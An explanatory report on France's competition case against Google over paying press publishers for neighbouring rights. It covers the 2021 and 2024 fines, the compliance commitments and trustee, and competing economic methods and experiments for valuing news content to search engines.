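Before that ruling, between the end of August and the start of September 2020, SEPM, APIG and AFP had each gone back to the Autorité to complain that Google had not obeyed the injunctions.

When publishers asked to discuss payment for the extracts Google was already showing, Google offered them a wider partnership called Publisher Curated News. Its main element was News Showcase, whose story panels give publishers more say over how their content appears (SiliconANGLE, 2021). The Autorité de la concurrence's *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies* (2021) notes that Showcase required new work from publishers, who had to choose the articles and make long extracts, or even whole articles, available to users. Google also linked Showcase to Subscribe with Google,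 a service for selling subscriptions that takes a percentage of sales.

Google offered one sum for the whole package, which included the press publishers' right but gave it no separate value. A publisher therefore could not tell whether Google was paying anything for the extracts or only for the new service. Publishers repeatedly asked for separate talks, and Google refused. The Autorité found that this breached the first injunction, which required Google to negotiate in good faith.

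Google had also limited which content and revenue the talks covered. It would pay only for titles with an official French status for political and general news, although under the law a publication's contribution to such news is only a factor in setting the amount. Google estimated that it earned more direct revenue from the titles it excluded than from those it included. For almost the whole period, it refused to pay news agencies for content that appeared in newspapers. It counted only advertising revenue from search pages that displayed press content, leaving out Google News, its Discover feed and all indirect revenue.

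Google complied no better with the second injunction, on information. For most of the talks, its figures covered only advertising on its search engine, and it provided data on Google News and Discover a few days before the deadline. L'Express, a weekly magazine, told the Autorité that Google had given it no formula or data to explain its offer. The daily Libération said it had no idea what value Google placed on the newspaper's rights.

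Google breached the fifth and sixth injunctions by linking payment for the press publishers' right to Showcase. A publisher that turned down the package risked appearing less prominently than competitors that had accepted it, and the same pressure had led publishers to grant free licences in 2019. Google was free to launch Showcase, and the sentence added by the Court of Appeal protected new services of that kind. But Google could not make access to the service depend on a single payment that absorbed the press publishers' right.

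APIG had by then signed an agreement with Google, but the Autorité gave this little weight because APIG had signed after the three-month deadline and had negotiated from a weaker position with less information. It added that publishers who had signed could use its decision as grounds to ask for changes to their contracts or to end them.

### The fine and the daily penalty

In Decision 21-D-17 of 12 July 2021, the Autorité fined Google 500 million euros for breaching injunctions 1, 2, 5 and 6. It described a "deliberate, elaborate and systematic strategy" of not complying with the first. De Silva called the fine the authority's largest for disobeying one of its rulings (Daily Sabah, 2021). *Google hit with $593 million antitrust fine in war over fees* (Sebag, 2021) ranked it as France's second-largest antitrust penalty on a single company.

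The Autorité also ordered Google to make a new offer, covering only existing uses, to any of the three complainants that formally asked to reopen talks. Google had to include an estimate of its total French revenue from displaying protected content and show how much came from the publisher or agency concerned. If Google took more than two months from the request, it would owe a penalty of 300,000 euros a day for each complainant, or up to 900,000 a day in all. At the full rate, the penalty would have matched the fine in about a year and a half.

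Google France said that it had acted in good faith and that the decision did not reflect how it uses news content, according to Hemmadi (2021), in *French competition authority fines Google up to €500M over publisher payments*. The fine was for disobeying the interim order. The Autorité never made a final ruling on whether the free-licence policy itself was an abuse, because it closed the main case in June 2022 in return for commitments from Google. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* (2024) records that Google appealed against the fine but withdrew the appeal. The Paris Court of Appeal took note of the withdrawal on 19 January 2023, and the fine became final.

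## Why did Google's commitments not settle the matter?

Google offered commitments in December 2021, five months after the 500 million euro fine and while the Autorité's main case against Google's free-licence policy was still open. The Autorité wanted the commitments to secure talks in which publishers could see how Google had arrived at its price, which its interim order had not done. It fined Google again 21 months after accepting them.

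Google first proposed commitments on 9 December 2021, six days after the investigators sent it their preliminary assessment. Publishers and news agencies had until the end of January to comment. After a hearing in April 2022, Google submitted four new versions and then a final one on 9 May. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments to create a framework for negotiating* (2022), the changes improved the text substantially. Google extended the commitments to all publishers covered by the French law, including those without the official status for political and general news that it had insisted on in 2020. The commitments also covered news agencies whose material appears in other companies' publications.

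The Autorité accepted the final version in Decision 22-D-13 of 21 June 2022. The commitments became binding on 27 July, when Google received the decision. Their five-year term, counted from that date, ends in July 2027, and the Autorité may renew it once for another five years.

| Commitment | What Google promised | Autorité's finding in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negotiate in good faith on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, make an offer (which may be zero) and update it every year by 1 February | Breach |
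| 2 | Send a set list of data within 10 working days, or 15 for collective talks, and answer further requests within 15 | Breach |
| 3 | Keep displaying content as the publisher has chosen during talks and arbitration | No breach |
| 4 | Make an offer that meets commitment 1 within three months, with arbitration if talks fail | Breach |
| 5 | Keep the talks from affecting indexing, ranking and display | No breach |
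| 6 | Keep the talks from affecting other business with publishers | Breach |
| 7 | Let publishers with earlier deals renegotiate without penalty | No breach |

Much of what Google committed to repeated the 2020 injunctions. The new parts were the data deadlines, the right to reopen old deals, the arbitration and an independent trustee. Google also promised to cooperate fully with the trustee, and the Autorité found that it broke that promise too.

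### The trustee and the arbitrators

On 7 October 2022, ten weeks after the commitments took effect, the Autorité de la concurrence approved the advisory firm Accuracy as monitoring trustee. The Autorité's *Related rights* (2022) lists the trustee's tasks, which include meeting Google every month, hearing publishers who ask for help and reporting to the Autorité every quarter. Accuracy can also settle certain disputes, such as whether a publisher is eligible or whether a request for more data is reasonable. Its opinions in these disputes bind Google but not publishers, who can go to court instead.

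The trustee, Accuracy, was also meant to reconcile publishers' need for data with Google's need to protect its business secrets. Google did not have to show publishers its most sensitive figures, such as its total revenue from search advertising in France, but it had to show them to Accuracy, which would check them on the publishers' behalf.

If three months of talks produced no agreement, either side could ask an arbitral tribunal to set the payment using the criteria in French law. Publishers could have Google pay all the arbitrators' fees, including on appeal. Arbitration filled the largest gap in the interim order, which gave nobody the power to set a price. But no one had used it by the time of the second fine, and the Autorité did not explain why. Publishers would still have had to pay lawyers and economists to argue their case, which was probably too expensive for many of the early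 applicants, who were small websites.

### Offers that nobody could reproduce

By 18 August 2023, 38 companies and organisations had asked for talks, on behalf of 86 websites. Google had made offers to 23 of them, covering 38 sites. It had told Accuracy that every offer would come with a note explaining how it was calculated.

The note often came late, according to the dates in the Autorité de la concurrence's Decision 24-D-03. Konbini, a news site for young readers, received its note one day after the offer and the publisher Scrineo after ten days, but the news site Atlantico waited more than three months. Éditions Nuit et Jour, which publishes the crime magazine Le Nouveau Détective, got its note more than four months after it had signed a contract. Humanoid, the company behind the technology sites Frandroid and Numerama, signed without ever receiving one.

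Publishers who did receive the note still could not check their offer. Google estimated one total for all eligible French press titles, then divided it according to how many visits each title received from search engines, as estimated by SimilarWeb, a web traffic measurement company. A publisher therefore needed both its own traffic figure and the total for all titles, but Google supplied only the first. Accuracy told the investigators that it could not reproduce the offers either.

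Scrineo asked for the SimilarWeb data in June 2023 but received only the figures for its own sites. The Autorité then calculated the missing total from several of Google's offers and got different results, although Google had used the same method and reference year for each. At least some of the offers therefore rested on wrong or inconsistent figures, which no publisher could have discovered alone.

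The notes were also incomplete. Google drew up at least eight versions and sent five to publishers. Some publishers got only one version for an offer that covered several years, though each year was calculated on different data. Google estimated search revenue from a sample of 1 percent of French searches, but in 2021 that sample brought in only 0.8 percent of revenue. Google told the investigators that it had corrected for the difference, but it had not told publishers about the gap or the correction. Éditions Nuit et Jour called the proposals "indecipherable". The Autorité also objected to what Google had left out of the total, above all most indirect revenue and headlines displayed on their own.

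The Autorité found that Google had breached commitment 4, which set a three-month limit for making offers, although Accuracy had concluded that all the offers were on time. The Autorité did not dispute the dates. It reasoned that Google had promised to make, within three months, an offer based on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, so an offer that failed this test did not count even if it arrived on time. The breach of commitment 4 therefore follows from the breach of commitment 1 and adds little to it.

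Google had more room for delay before the three months began. The period starts only when a publisher has made a complete request, which requires an online form, a set of documents and a signed confidentiality agreement. Google also decides first whether the publisher is eligible. A footnote in the Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1* (2026), the current list of data that Google must supply, covers publishers that Google first rejects and later accepts. Their negotiation period starts on the day Google tells them of the change, so the weeks lost to a mistaken rejection do not count towards the three months.

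### Missing data and missing updates

Google sent data reports to all 38 applicants it considered eligible, but it produced none for specialist titles hosted on a larger site's web address, such as the sailing magazine Voiles et Voiliers on Ouest-France's site. Google blamed technical limits. In June 2023 it proposed a workaround that satisfied Accuracy, but the publishers still had no reports for these titles in October.

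Google had also committed to report its advertising revenue from up to six further searches that a user made in the same visit after seeing press content. It reported only the share of this revenue that it attributed to press content. Publishers wanted the full figure so they could argue about what that share should be, but Google had in effect decided it before they saw the data.

Even complete reports would have been of limited use, because Google did not base its offers on them. The reports and the offers often covered different periods, and Google left most of the reported figures out of its calculation. From June 2023, Google stated in its notes that the two were not linked. The Autorité considered that this deprived the duty to share data of most of its value. Publishers could see, for example, how often Google had displayed their articles, but not whether more displays would have meant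 more money.

Many contracts lacked the yearly update. The agreements with Keleops (which runs the technology sites Presse-citron and Journal du Geek), Éditions Nuit et Jour and the publisher of Atlantico had no update clause. Four others, including Konbini's, updated only the payment for Google's main search service. They fixed the payments for Google News, the Discover feed and indirect revenue for the life of the contract, although Google's own estimates of all three rose between November 2021 and June 2023.

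In January 2023, shortly before the first update was due, Google asked for another month. It said American stock market rules prevented it from sharing revenue data before its annual results, expected around 2 February. The Autorité gave it 48 hours from the date of publication, for that year only. It noted that Google had known of the problem since early December, had provided no legal analysis and had chosen the 1 February deadline itself. The update concerned a single publisher, Humanoid. Google's difficulty was probably real, since the current data list lets the Autorité approve a later date. But Google had spent five months revising the commitments and could have raised the problem then.

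### The trustee's experience

Accuracy relied mostly on Google for the information it needed to check Google's conduct. On 16 November 2022, Google launched an automated system to handle publishers' requests, send them offers and conclude the contracts. Accuracy heard of it only in passing, at a monthly meeting on 5 December. Until April 2023, Google answered questions about the ranking and display of publishers' content by pointing to its internal rules and safeguards, so Accuracy could not verify those commitments. Accuracy had to wait until October 2023, more than fourteen months after the commitments took effect, to check whether Google kept the talks separate from its other business with publishers.

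Google and Accuracy also argued about money. Google had agreed to pay Accuracy's invoices on receipt but took 43 days on average, and payment for a month's work came 72 to 136 days after it. Such waits are common in business, but these mattered more because Accuracy was also judging Google.

The most revealing dispute was over whether Google or the Autorité should hear of a problem first. Accuracy's mandate required it, without delay, to talk to Google when it had doubts about compliance and to inform the Autorité when Google failed to comply. After Accuracy's first critical report in January 2023, Google complained that it should have been warned beforehand. In April, Google asked Accuracy to express any concern in a set formula that named the commitment and the reason, and said it would otherwise consider Accuracy in breach of its mandate.

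Google had some support for this in the text. Early warnings can also help publishers, because a company can correct a fault within weeks of hearing about it, and Google did improve its notes after Accuracy's criticism. But if a company can correct every breach after a private warning, it risks nothing by committing one. The Autorité took this view and described Google's requests as an attempt to adapt its behaviour before the investigators learned of a breach.

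Google also refused to give all applicants a report by Accuracy's intellectual property experts on which publishers and content qualify for payment, arguing that publishers it had judged ineligible fell outside the commitments. Those publishers needed the report most, because it would have helped them decide whether to challenge their rejection.

Accuracy, the monitoring trustee, was more lenient than the Autorité. Its third quarterly report, of 7 July 2023, found that Google's changes had made the talks significantly more transparent and that the criteria were now objective enough. On 20 July the Autorité opened a case on its own initiative, and it later found that Google had been in breach from the first day. Accuracy seems to have assessed how much Google had improved, while the Autorité assessed whether Google had complied from the start. French case law supports the stricter view, since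 a company that proposes commitments must make sure in advance that it can carry them out, and the Autorité is not bound by a trustee's assessment. The Autorité was also unimpressed when Google asked in March 2023 what "transparent, objective and non-discriminatory" meant, since Google had used those words in its own proposal 15 months earlier.

### The settlement

The investigators sent Google their report on 13 October 2023. Google then asked for a settlement, which French law offers to companies that do not contest the objections against them. The Autorité's General Rapporteur, who heads its investigators, proposes a minimum and maximum fine and may take into account a company's promise to change its conduct. If the company agrees, the Autorité's decision-making board sets the fine within that range.

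Google signed the settlement on 22 December 2023 and confirmed it at a hearing on 24 January 2024. It agreed not to contest the breaches but did not admit guilt. On 15 March the Autorité set the fine at 250 million euros. The public version of the decision does not state the settlement's range of possible fines or show how the Autorité arrived at the figure. It describes the breaches more briefly than a contested decision would have to, and Google gave up the chance to challenge the findings in court. In return, Google knew the maximum fine in advance. Google's public explanation for settling was that it was time to move on (Reuters, *French competition watchdog hits Google with 250 million euro fine*, 2024).

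As part of the settlement, Google (2024) also set out corrective measures. It would explain how it had calculated each offer and send the methodology for every year the offer covered. It would replace SimilarWeb's estimates with its own records of how often it displayed each publisher's content, and stop refusing to pay publishers whose share was less than 100 euros. It also promised to change how it estimated indirect revenue. Accuracy would get a French-speaking contact in Paris and have its invoices paid on time. Google accepted that the trustee's duty to raise doubts gave Google no "grace period", and offered to meet the investigators regularly, for example twice a year.

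These measures have a weaker legal status than the commitments. The Autorité took note of them and annexed them to its decision, but they do not change the commitments or limit what Google owes under them. Google could carry out every measure and still be fined again if publishers did not get what the commitments guarantee. This protects publishers from an agreement that Google and the investigators reached without them, but it also leaves Google without a clear statement of what it must do to comply.

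The binding data list later included some of the promised changes. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Annexe 1* (2024), revised that July, requires a report for each site and sub-site. The version in force since 31 March 2026 has 22 items, including Google's advertising revenue from searches that follow a display of press content. That revenue is no longer reduced to the share that Google attributed to the press.

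### The fines against Alphabet's turnover

French law caps a fine for breaking commitments at 10 percent of the group's highest annual worldwide turnover in the relevant period. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had a turnover of 268.6 billion euros in 2022, the year the Autorité used for the second fine. In 2020, the year before the first fine, its turnover was 182.5 billion dollars, or about 160 billion euros at that year's average exchange rate.

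| | Fine of July 2021 | Fine of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €500 million | €250 million |
| Alphabet's turnover | about €160 billion (2020) | €268.6 billion (2022) |
| Fine as a share of turnover | 0.31% | 0.09% |
| Maximum fine (10% of turnover) | about €16 billion | €26.86 billion |
| Fine as a share of the maximum | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The second fine equalled about eight hours of Alphabet's 2022 turnover. It was half the first fine in euros and less than a third of it as a share of turnover, even though the Autorité was fining Google for disobedience for the second time in the same dispute. The settlement explains some of the difference, and the first case also involved what the Autorité called a deliberate strategy.

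Worldwide turnover is a poor measure of what Google stood to gain, though. Payments to the French press are a tiny part of Alphabet's business, so a fine that is small relative to Alphabet's turnover could still exceed what Google saved by not complying.

### When delay pays

A company that thinks only about money will compare what it saves by delaying with the expected fine. The saving is the amount saved each month multiplied by the months of delay. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the probability of receiving it.

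Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform owes publishers 10 million euros a month and pays 4 million while it disputes the rest. It saves 6 million a month, or 180 million over 30 months, and risks a fine of 250 million.

| Invented case | Saving | Expected fine | Result for the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a fine | €180 million | €125 million | Gains €55 million |
| 90% chance of a fine | €180 million | €225 million | Loses €45 million |
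| 50% chance, and the platform later repays two-thirds of what it withheld | €60 million | €125 million | Loses €65 million |

With these figures, delay is profitable for the platform as long as the chance of a fine is below 72 percent. The third case shows how much the result depends on back payments. Google's commitments covered past years, so publishers could in principle recover what it had withheld. But a publisher that needs money now may accept a low offer for the whole period, and the platform then permanently saves what the publisher gives up.

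A daily penalty deters a platform more than a larger fine would. The Autorité threatened one in 2021 that came to about 9 million euros a month for each complainant. If the platform in the example was sure the penalty would follow, it would lose money from the first month, even with a single complainant. The March 2024 decision contains no such penalty.

The Autorité found that Google's breaches lasted from 27 July 2022 to 13 October 2023, so the fine came to about 17 million euros a month. Had Google known that the fine was coming, delay would have been profitable only if it saved more than that each month. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, because the public version of the decision leaves out the sums Google offered. Google's interim payment to German publishers, about 3.2 million euros a year, suggests that, at the prices Google itself proposes, the saving was far smaller.

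Google may have had reasons to hold out beyond what it would pay in France, since a generous formula there would have encouraged publishers elsewhere to ask for the same. Debroux (2024), in *Google and the French Neighbouring Rights Saga*, saw a very similar pattern in Google's conduct in California at the time. But some of the breaches the Autorité listed, such as the missing reports for sub-sites, look more like poor preparation than calculated delay.

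### The case for the commitments

By August 2023 seven companies had signed contracts with Google under the commitments, and more followed. MLex's *French Google case sets example on how commitments can catch new AI* reports the view that "well-designed commitments" can create a strong framework for negotiations and deal with new uses of press content by AI. One such use did fall under the commitments, since the breach of commitment 6 concerned Google's chatbot Bard. Publishers could not keep their content out of Bard without also leaving Google's search results.

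APIG, one of the original complainants, told the investigators that the Autorité's decisions had significantly improved transparency, but that the data still gave only a partial understanding of how Google valued the press publishers' right. The French approach also compares well with Germany's. Google had to make French publishers an offer within three months, while the German arbitration had produced no final price after four years.

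However, a signed contract does not prove that the price was fair, and at least two of the seven companies signed before they saw how Google calculated it. Publishers with older deals could reopen them free of charge, but none asked to until the autumn of 2023, more than a year after the commitments took effect. Some may have been content with their deals, while others may have seen little point in asking for a new offer that they could not check any better than the old one.

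## How is the value of press content calculated?

French publishers lacked the figures to check Google's offers, and they had never agreed with Google on how to turn such figures into a price. Any method has to settle three things: which of the platform's income counts (the revenue base), how much of that income press content brings in (the attribution) and what share of that amount goes to publishers (the split).

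French law defines the revenue to be shared but gives little guidance on how to divide it. Article L. 218-4 of the Intellectual Property Code, created by the 2019 law, bases payment on the platform's revenue of every kind, direct or indirect. Direct revenue comes from advertising shown beside press content. Indirect revenue comes from the users and data that press content brings to the platform's services as a whole. The article lists factors the parties should consider in dividing this revenue: the publisher's investment, its contribution to political and general news, and how much platforms use its work. It sets no percentage or method of attribution. If a proportional share is impractical to work out, the platform may pay a lump sum.

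Publishers may have to sue for the data the article entitles them to. AFP, for example, asked a court to make X, formerly Twitter, hand over these data within 30 days or pay 2,000 euros for each day of delay (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2024).

### How much the revenue base matters

Suppose, with invented figures, that a platform earns 5 million euros a year from advertising beside press content. It earns another 45 million indirectly, because press content attracts users who later click on other advertisements. Publishers receive 20 percent of whichever revenue is included in the calculation.

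| Revenue that counts (invented figures) | Base | Payment at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct revenue only | €5 million | €1 million |
| Direct revenue and a tenth of indirect revenue | €9.5 million | €1.9 million |
| All direct and indirect revenue | €50 million | €10 million |

Including indirect revenue raises the payment tenfold, although the publishers' percentage stays the same. Publishers could not get as much by bargaining for a higher percentage of direct revenue, since even all of it would give them only 5 million euros. But the 45 million euros of indirect revenue is the hardest figure to establish. A platform can count the advertisements on a page that shows a newspaper article, whereas estimating indirect revenue requires knowing what users would have done without the article.

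### Google's formula

According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03* (2024), the total that Google divided among French titles under its commitments had four parts: Google Search, the Discover feed, Google News and "other indirect revenues".

For Search, Google took the advertising revenue of each results page that contained press content and divided it equally among the page's unpaid results. The shares assigned to press results formed a base, and publishers received a percentage of it. If a page earned 1 euro and three of its ten unpaid results came from the press, 0.30 euros went into the base. The public version of the decision redacts the percentage, which Google defended as within the usual range for other neighbouring rights.

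Discover carried no advertising in France, so Google estimated its value from countries where it does. Google did not name the countries or show the calculation, because it considered the details commercially sensitive. Google News carries no advertising anywhere. Google valued it at a percentage of the Discover estimate, then applied a separate rate to reflect how much the service depends on the press.

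For other indirect revenue, Google added a fixed percentage of the first three payments. It had agreed on this percentage with publishers before the commitments took effect, and later applicants could not negotiate it. Because the method ties indirect revenue to direct revenue, the payment would not change if press content brought in many people who later clicked on advertisements for shoes.

Google divided the total according to search traffic and added a supplement for titles officially classed as general news. DVP, a society that collects payments for part of the French press, found that a site with many displays could receive a small sum. For news agencies, Google used a ratio based on the number of journalists they employ. The Autorité could not tell which revenue Google applied the ratio to.

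The Autorité also criticised the equal division of each page's revenue, because a link at the top attracts far more clicks than one further down. But press results often appear near the bottom of the page, and Google (2024) calculated that weighting them by position would reduce total payments to publishers. Google advised against the change and left the decision to the Autorité, which did not insist. Equal division is therefore fairly generous to the press as a whole, even if it is unfair to the titles that rank highest.

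### Indirect revenue at the margin

The Autorité objected mainly that Google had reduced indirect revenue to a marginal share of the revenue base. The lump sum Google included for indirect revenue came to less than 1 percent of its search advertising revenue in France in 2022. Google also told publishers that it had no proof that press content caused any indirect revenue, and that it included the sum only because the Autorité required it to.

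The Autorité answered with the Paris Court of Appeal's ruling of October 2020, in which the court wrote that Google benefits from the advertisements beside press content and "above all" from the attractiveness that this content gives its search engine. The Autorité concluded from the words "above all" that indirect revenue must be the largest part of what Google earns from the press, although the court had measured neither direct nor indirect revenue.

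Google's own data on sessions, meaning a user's continuous periods of activity on its services, gave the Autorité some support. Sessions that included a visit to Google News or Discover earned over 50 percent more on average than those that did not, and sessions in which Google displayed protected content also earned more than the rest. However, longer sessions give a user more chances both to open Google News and to click on an advertisement, even if neither leads to the other. The figures are consistent with press content raising revenue, but they do not show that it does.

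The Autorité could find a breach without settling the cause. It had to decide whether Google's lump sum reflected the scale of the revenue from press content, as the law requires, and Google had offered no measurement to justify such a small sum. The Autorité did not propose a percentage either, so publishers learned that the sum was too low but not what it should have been.

### Headlines at zero

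Google paid nothing for headlines that it displayed without a text extract or picture, because it treated all of them as exempt "very short extracts". The Autorité and the Paris Court of Appeal had both rejected this blanket rule. Some headlines may be short enough to qualify, but others give away the main facts of the story, so Google has to distinguish between them. The Autorité suggested setting a character count above which Google would pay for a headline.

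In September 2022, between 20 and 30 percent of displays in Google News showed only a headline. In the invented example, if headlines accounted for a quarter of the 50 million euro base, leaving them out would cut the payment from 10 million to 7.5 million euros. A platform that pays for extracts but not for headlines can also reduce its bill by showing more headlines without extracts.

Google had left some services out of the calculation. The Autorité de la concurrence noted that Google Maps, Google Finance and Google Trends also display press content, and Google agreed to add such services to the data it shares and to its offers.

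Meta has had a similar dispute with French publishers. According to the slides of the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité imposes interim measures and orders Meta to negotiate* (2026), Meta insisted on a single method of calculation and did not consider the alternatives that APIG and DVP proposed. It offered to pay only for content that users posted on Facebook, excluding its other services, and did not disclose the revenue it earned from press content. In July 2026 the Autorité ordered Meta to negotiate on objective criteria and to supply the necessary information within 15 days.

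### What publishers' estimates measure

Publishers have responded to the platforms' low offers with their own studies. The most influential, *The value of journalistic content for the Google search engine in Switzerland* (Johann, Drazilova and colleagues, 2023), puts the fair payment at 154 million Swiss francs a year. The consultancy FehrAdvice carried it out for the Swiss publishers' association, which was campaigning for a press publishers' right in Switzerland.

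Johann and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,573 people in January and February 2023. Participants chose politics, business or society, then saw a page of real Google results on a current topic, such as the crisis at the bank Credit Suisse. A random half saw the normal page. For the others, the researchers replaced all media results with results from later pages.

People who saw the normal page were somewhat more satisfied, rating it 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9. They also found an answer more often, 73 percent of the time compared with 67 percent. When asked to choose, 70 percent of all participants preferred a Google with journalistic content, and on average they would have paid 16 percent more for it.

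*Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023) used the same 70 percent to estimate what Google owes American publishers. Economists from the Brattle Group, a consultancy, wrote it with academics from Columbia University and the University of Houston. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, paid for part of the Brattle economists' work.

| Step | Johann and colleagues, Switzerland | Holder and colleagues, United States |
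|---|---|---|
| Google's search advertising revenue | CHF 999 million | about $60 billion |
| Share from searches for information | 55%, or CHF 549 million | 50%, or about $30 billion |
| Share credited to news | 70%, or CHF 385 million | 70%, or about $21 billion |
| Publishers' share | 40%, or CHF 154 million | 50%, or $10–12 billion |

Holder and colleagues added $1.9 billion for Facebook, half of the advertising revenue they assigned to news. They based this estimate on a survey showing that users spent about 13 percent of their Facebook time on news. Their total for Google and Facebook was $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year.

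Both calculations are weakest where they attribute revenue to news. Johann and colleagues asked people whether they preferred Google with or without news, and credited news with 70 percent of the revenue from searches for information, reasoning that everyone who preferred the version with news might leave Google if news disappeared. Holder and colleagues went further and described news as indispensable to these users. But people who prefer a search engine with news may still use one without it.

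In the Swiss experiment, 8 percent fewer participants would have used Google for their next search after seeing the page without media. Using this 8 percent instead of the 70 percent lowers the payment from 154 million francs to about 18 million. This figure is rough, because one search in an experiment is weak evidence of habits over a year, but it is based on how people expected to search rather than on a general preference.

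The step before it is also doubtful, because Johann and colleagues count any search for information, including one for a recipe, and assume that such searches earn as much per query as searches for flights or shoes. Project DISCO, a blog run by a technology industry association whose members include Google, objected that not all of these searches reflect an interest in journalism. Google had told the Autorité that news-related searches made up at most 3 percent of the total. Holder and colleagues mention a finding by Australia's competition authority that 8 to 14 percent of searches there brought up Google's panel of top news stories. Using that range instead of their 35 percent would reduce Google's payment to about 2.4 to 4.2 billion dollars. They rejected it because they wanted to measure how much users want news, not how often Google shows it.

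To split the revenue between Google and publishers, Johann and colleagues started from AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on other companies' websites. Google passes 51 to 68 percent of AdSense revenue to those sites and keeps the rest. Johann and colleagues reversed the proportions, giving publishers roughly the share that Google keeps, because a search engine contributes more by bringing many sources together.

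Holder and colleagues based their equal split on past licensing deals and bargaining theory. In the mathematician John Nash's theory, two parties with equal bargaining skill each get what they could have got alone, plus half of what they gain by cooperating. Holder and colleagues instead divided revenue. They accepted that the payment should be reduced by the value of the readers platforms already send to publishers, but had no reliable American data to estimate it.

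The economist Hal Singer, whose analysis the paper cites, would give publishers all the revenue that Facebook earns from news, because he thinks a competitive market would pay them that much. Even a 30 percent share would give publishers 6 to 7 billion dollars a year from Google. Changing the split therefore affects the result much less than replacing the 70 percent figure.

In Germany, the publishers' figure comes from Corint Media, a party to the dispute, which asked Google for 420 million euros for 2022. That is more than 130 times the 3.2 million a year that Google later agreed to pay for the time being. The claim shows what publishers want and gives the arbitration board one end of a range. Corint Media's later studies of how much press content Google and Microsoft use may help with the split, but they do not show how much revenue that use brings in.

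### Subtracting the value of traffic

Italy's regulator, AGCOM, offers the clearest example of deducting what publishers gain from platforms. When talks fail, AGCOM sets the payment using criteria in a January 2023 regulation that Di Giorgi describes. It starts with the advertising revenue that the platform earns from the publisher's articles and subtracts what the publisher earns from visitors the platform sends. The publisher receives up to 70 percent of what remains. The percentage depends on factors such as the publisher's online readership, the number of journalists it employs, its investment in technology and how long it has been in business.

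In a hypothetical example, a platform earns 10 million euros from a publisher's articles and sends the publisher visitors worth 6 million. The publisher can receive at most 70% of the remaining 4 million, or 2.8 million. If the visitors are worth 10 million, the publisher receives nothing, whatever the percentage. A publisher therefore benefits from showing that the platform sends it few valuable readers, while the platform benefits from showing that it sends many.

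The best evidence on the value of this traffic comes from the closure of Google News in Spain, where Calzada and Gil measured an 11 percent fall in visits to news sites. The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jenő Pál compared Spanish users of Google News with similar people who had not used it. After the closure, the Google News users read about 20 percent less news overall and viewed about 10 percent fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers lost most of these views, while large ones saw no significant change. A deduction for traffic could therefore cost a small local site more than a national daily, although the small site has less bargaining power.

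These studies measure how much publishers benefited from Google News, but not how much Google benefited from publishers. They also provide little evidence about Google's search engine, which kept linking to Spanish newspapers throughout. Holder and colleagues wrongly state that Google dropped Spanish news from its search results.

### Google's removal test

Holder and colleagues thought the best way to measure what news is worth to a platform would be to remove it for a random group of users and compare revenue. They considered this impractical because advertisers would have to choose which version of the platform to advertise on, but Google ran almost exactly this test a year later.

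From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, Google removed 13,409 European press websites from Search, Discover and Google News for 1 percent of its users in Belgium, Croatia, Denmark, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain. Another 1 percent served as a control group. Google had first compared two groups that saw identical results, to check that they behaved alike. Liu (2025), a director of economics at Google, describes the experiment in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content*. Displays of the removed sites fell by 96 to 99 percent.

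The table shows the differences between the two groups in the last four weeks. The 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data.

| Measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of Search | −0.77% | −0.97% to −0.58% |
| Daily users of Discover | −5.47% | −5.77% to −5.16% |
| Advertising revenue from Search | +0.02% | −0.48% to +0.52% |
| Advertising revenue from Discover | −2.03% | −3.16% to −0.91% |
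| Advertising revenue from all Google services | −0.03% | −0.49% to +0.43% |

Google lost a few users but no measurable revenue. Liu attributes this to people searching less for news but still using Google for the commercial searches that bring in its income. The result is strong evidence against the publishers' estimates. The test covered all of a user's searches, so it would have picked up people who came for the news and stayed to shop, which the Autorité thought was the source of much of the indirect revenue. Random assignment also avoids the problem with the French session data, since heavy users were equally likely to be in either group. Liu (2025) adds in *Our experiment on the value of European news content* that the consultancy Coalfire later assessed the test and confirmed that Google had set it up and calculated the results accurately.

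But the test does not show that the value is zero. The data are consistent with a loss of up to about half a percent of search revenue, or up to 4.8 million francs a year on Google's estimated Swiss search revenue of 999 million francs. This is far below the 385 million that Johann and colleagues credited to news, but it would matter to small newspapers. The lump sum that Google offered French publishers for indirect revenue may also be too small for such a test to detect.

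Discover did lose revenue, about 9 percent in Belgium and 10 percent in Denmark. It also lost users until the test ended, and Liu projected that the decline would level off at 7.3 percent. Discover contributes little to Google's income, but it depends heavily on the press. Google estimated that more than half of what Discover displayed in France in 2022 contained protected content.

The test is weakest on the value of personal data. Google could link the removal of news to the advertisements it places on other websites only for logged-in users. For them, the interval ran from a loss of 2.14 percent to a gain of 1.29 percent. That interval is too wide to reveal a modest benefit from knowing what people read.

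### What the test left in place

Press Gazette, a British trade publication, considered the test technically impressive but pointed out that users could still find news from outside the European Union, including from British and American sites. Infobae, an Argentine news site, was among the sites that gained the most clicks. The test is therefore a fair measure of what European publishers add for Google, since foreign sites would still be there if they withdrew, but a poor measure of what journalism as a whole is worth to a search engine.

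Google also did not tell the users in the test what it had done. Press Gazette argues that a real withdrawal would be public and permanent, so rival search engines could advertise that they still had the news, and phone makers that use Google as their default search engine might object. It compares the test to removing one leg from a centipede, which can still walk, unlike one with no legs.

The comparison is only partly right. Each person in the test group lost almost all European press content, so the test did measure how individuals behave without it. But a test on 1 percent of users cannot capture a reaction that depends on everyone knowing about the removal, such as a newspaper campaign urging readers to switch to Bing. It also cannot capture changes that take years. FehrAdvice's *Removing Journalism from Google Is Not Neutral* (2025) argues that the real harm would be a gradual loss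 of users' trust. That is possible, but neither the Swiss experiment nor Google's test lasted long enough to measure it.

The test also ran over Black Friday, Christmas and the January sales. Both groups faced the same season, so this does not bias the comparison, but shopping may have made losses harder to see than in a quieter month.

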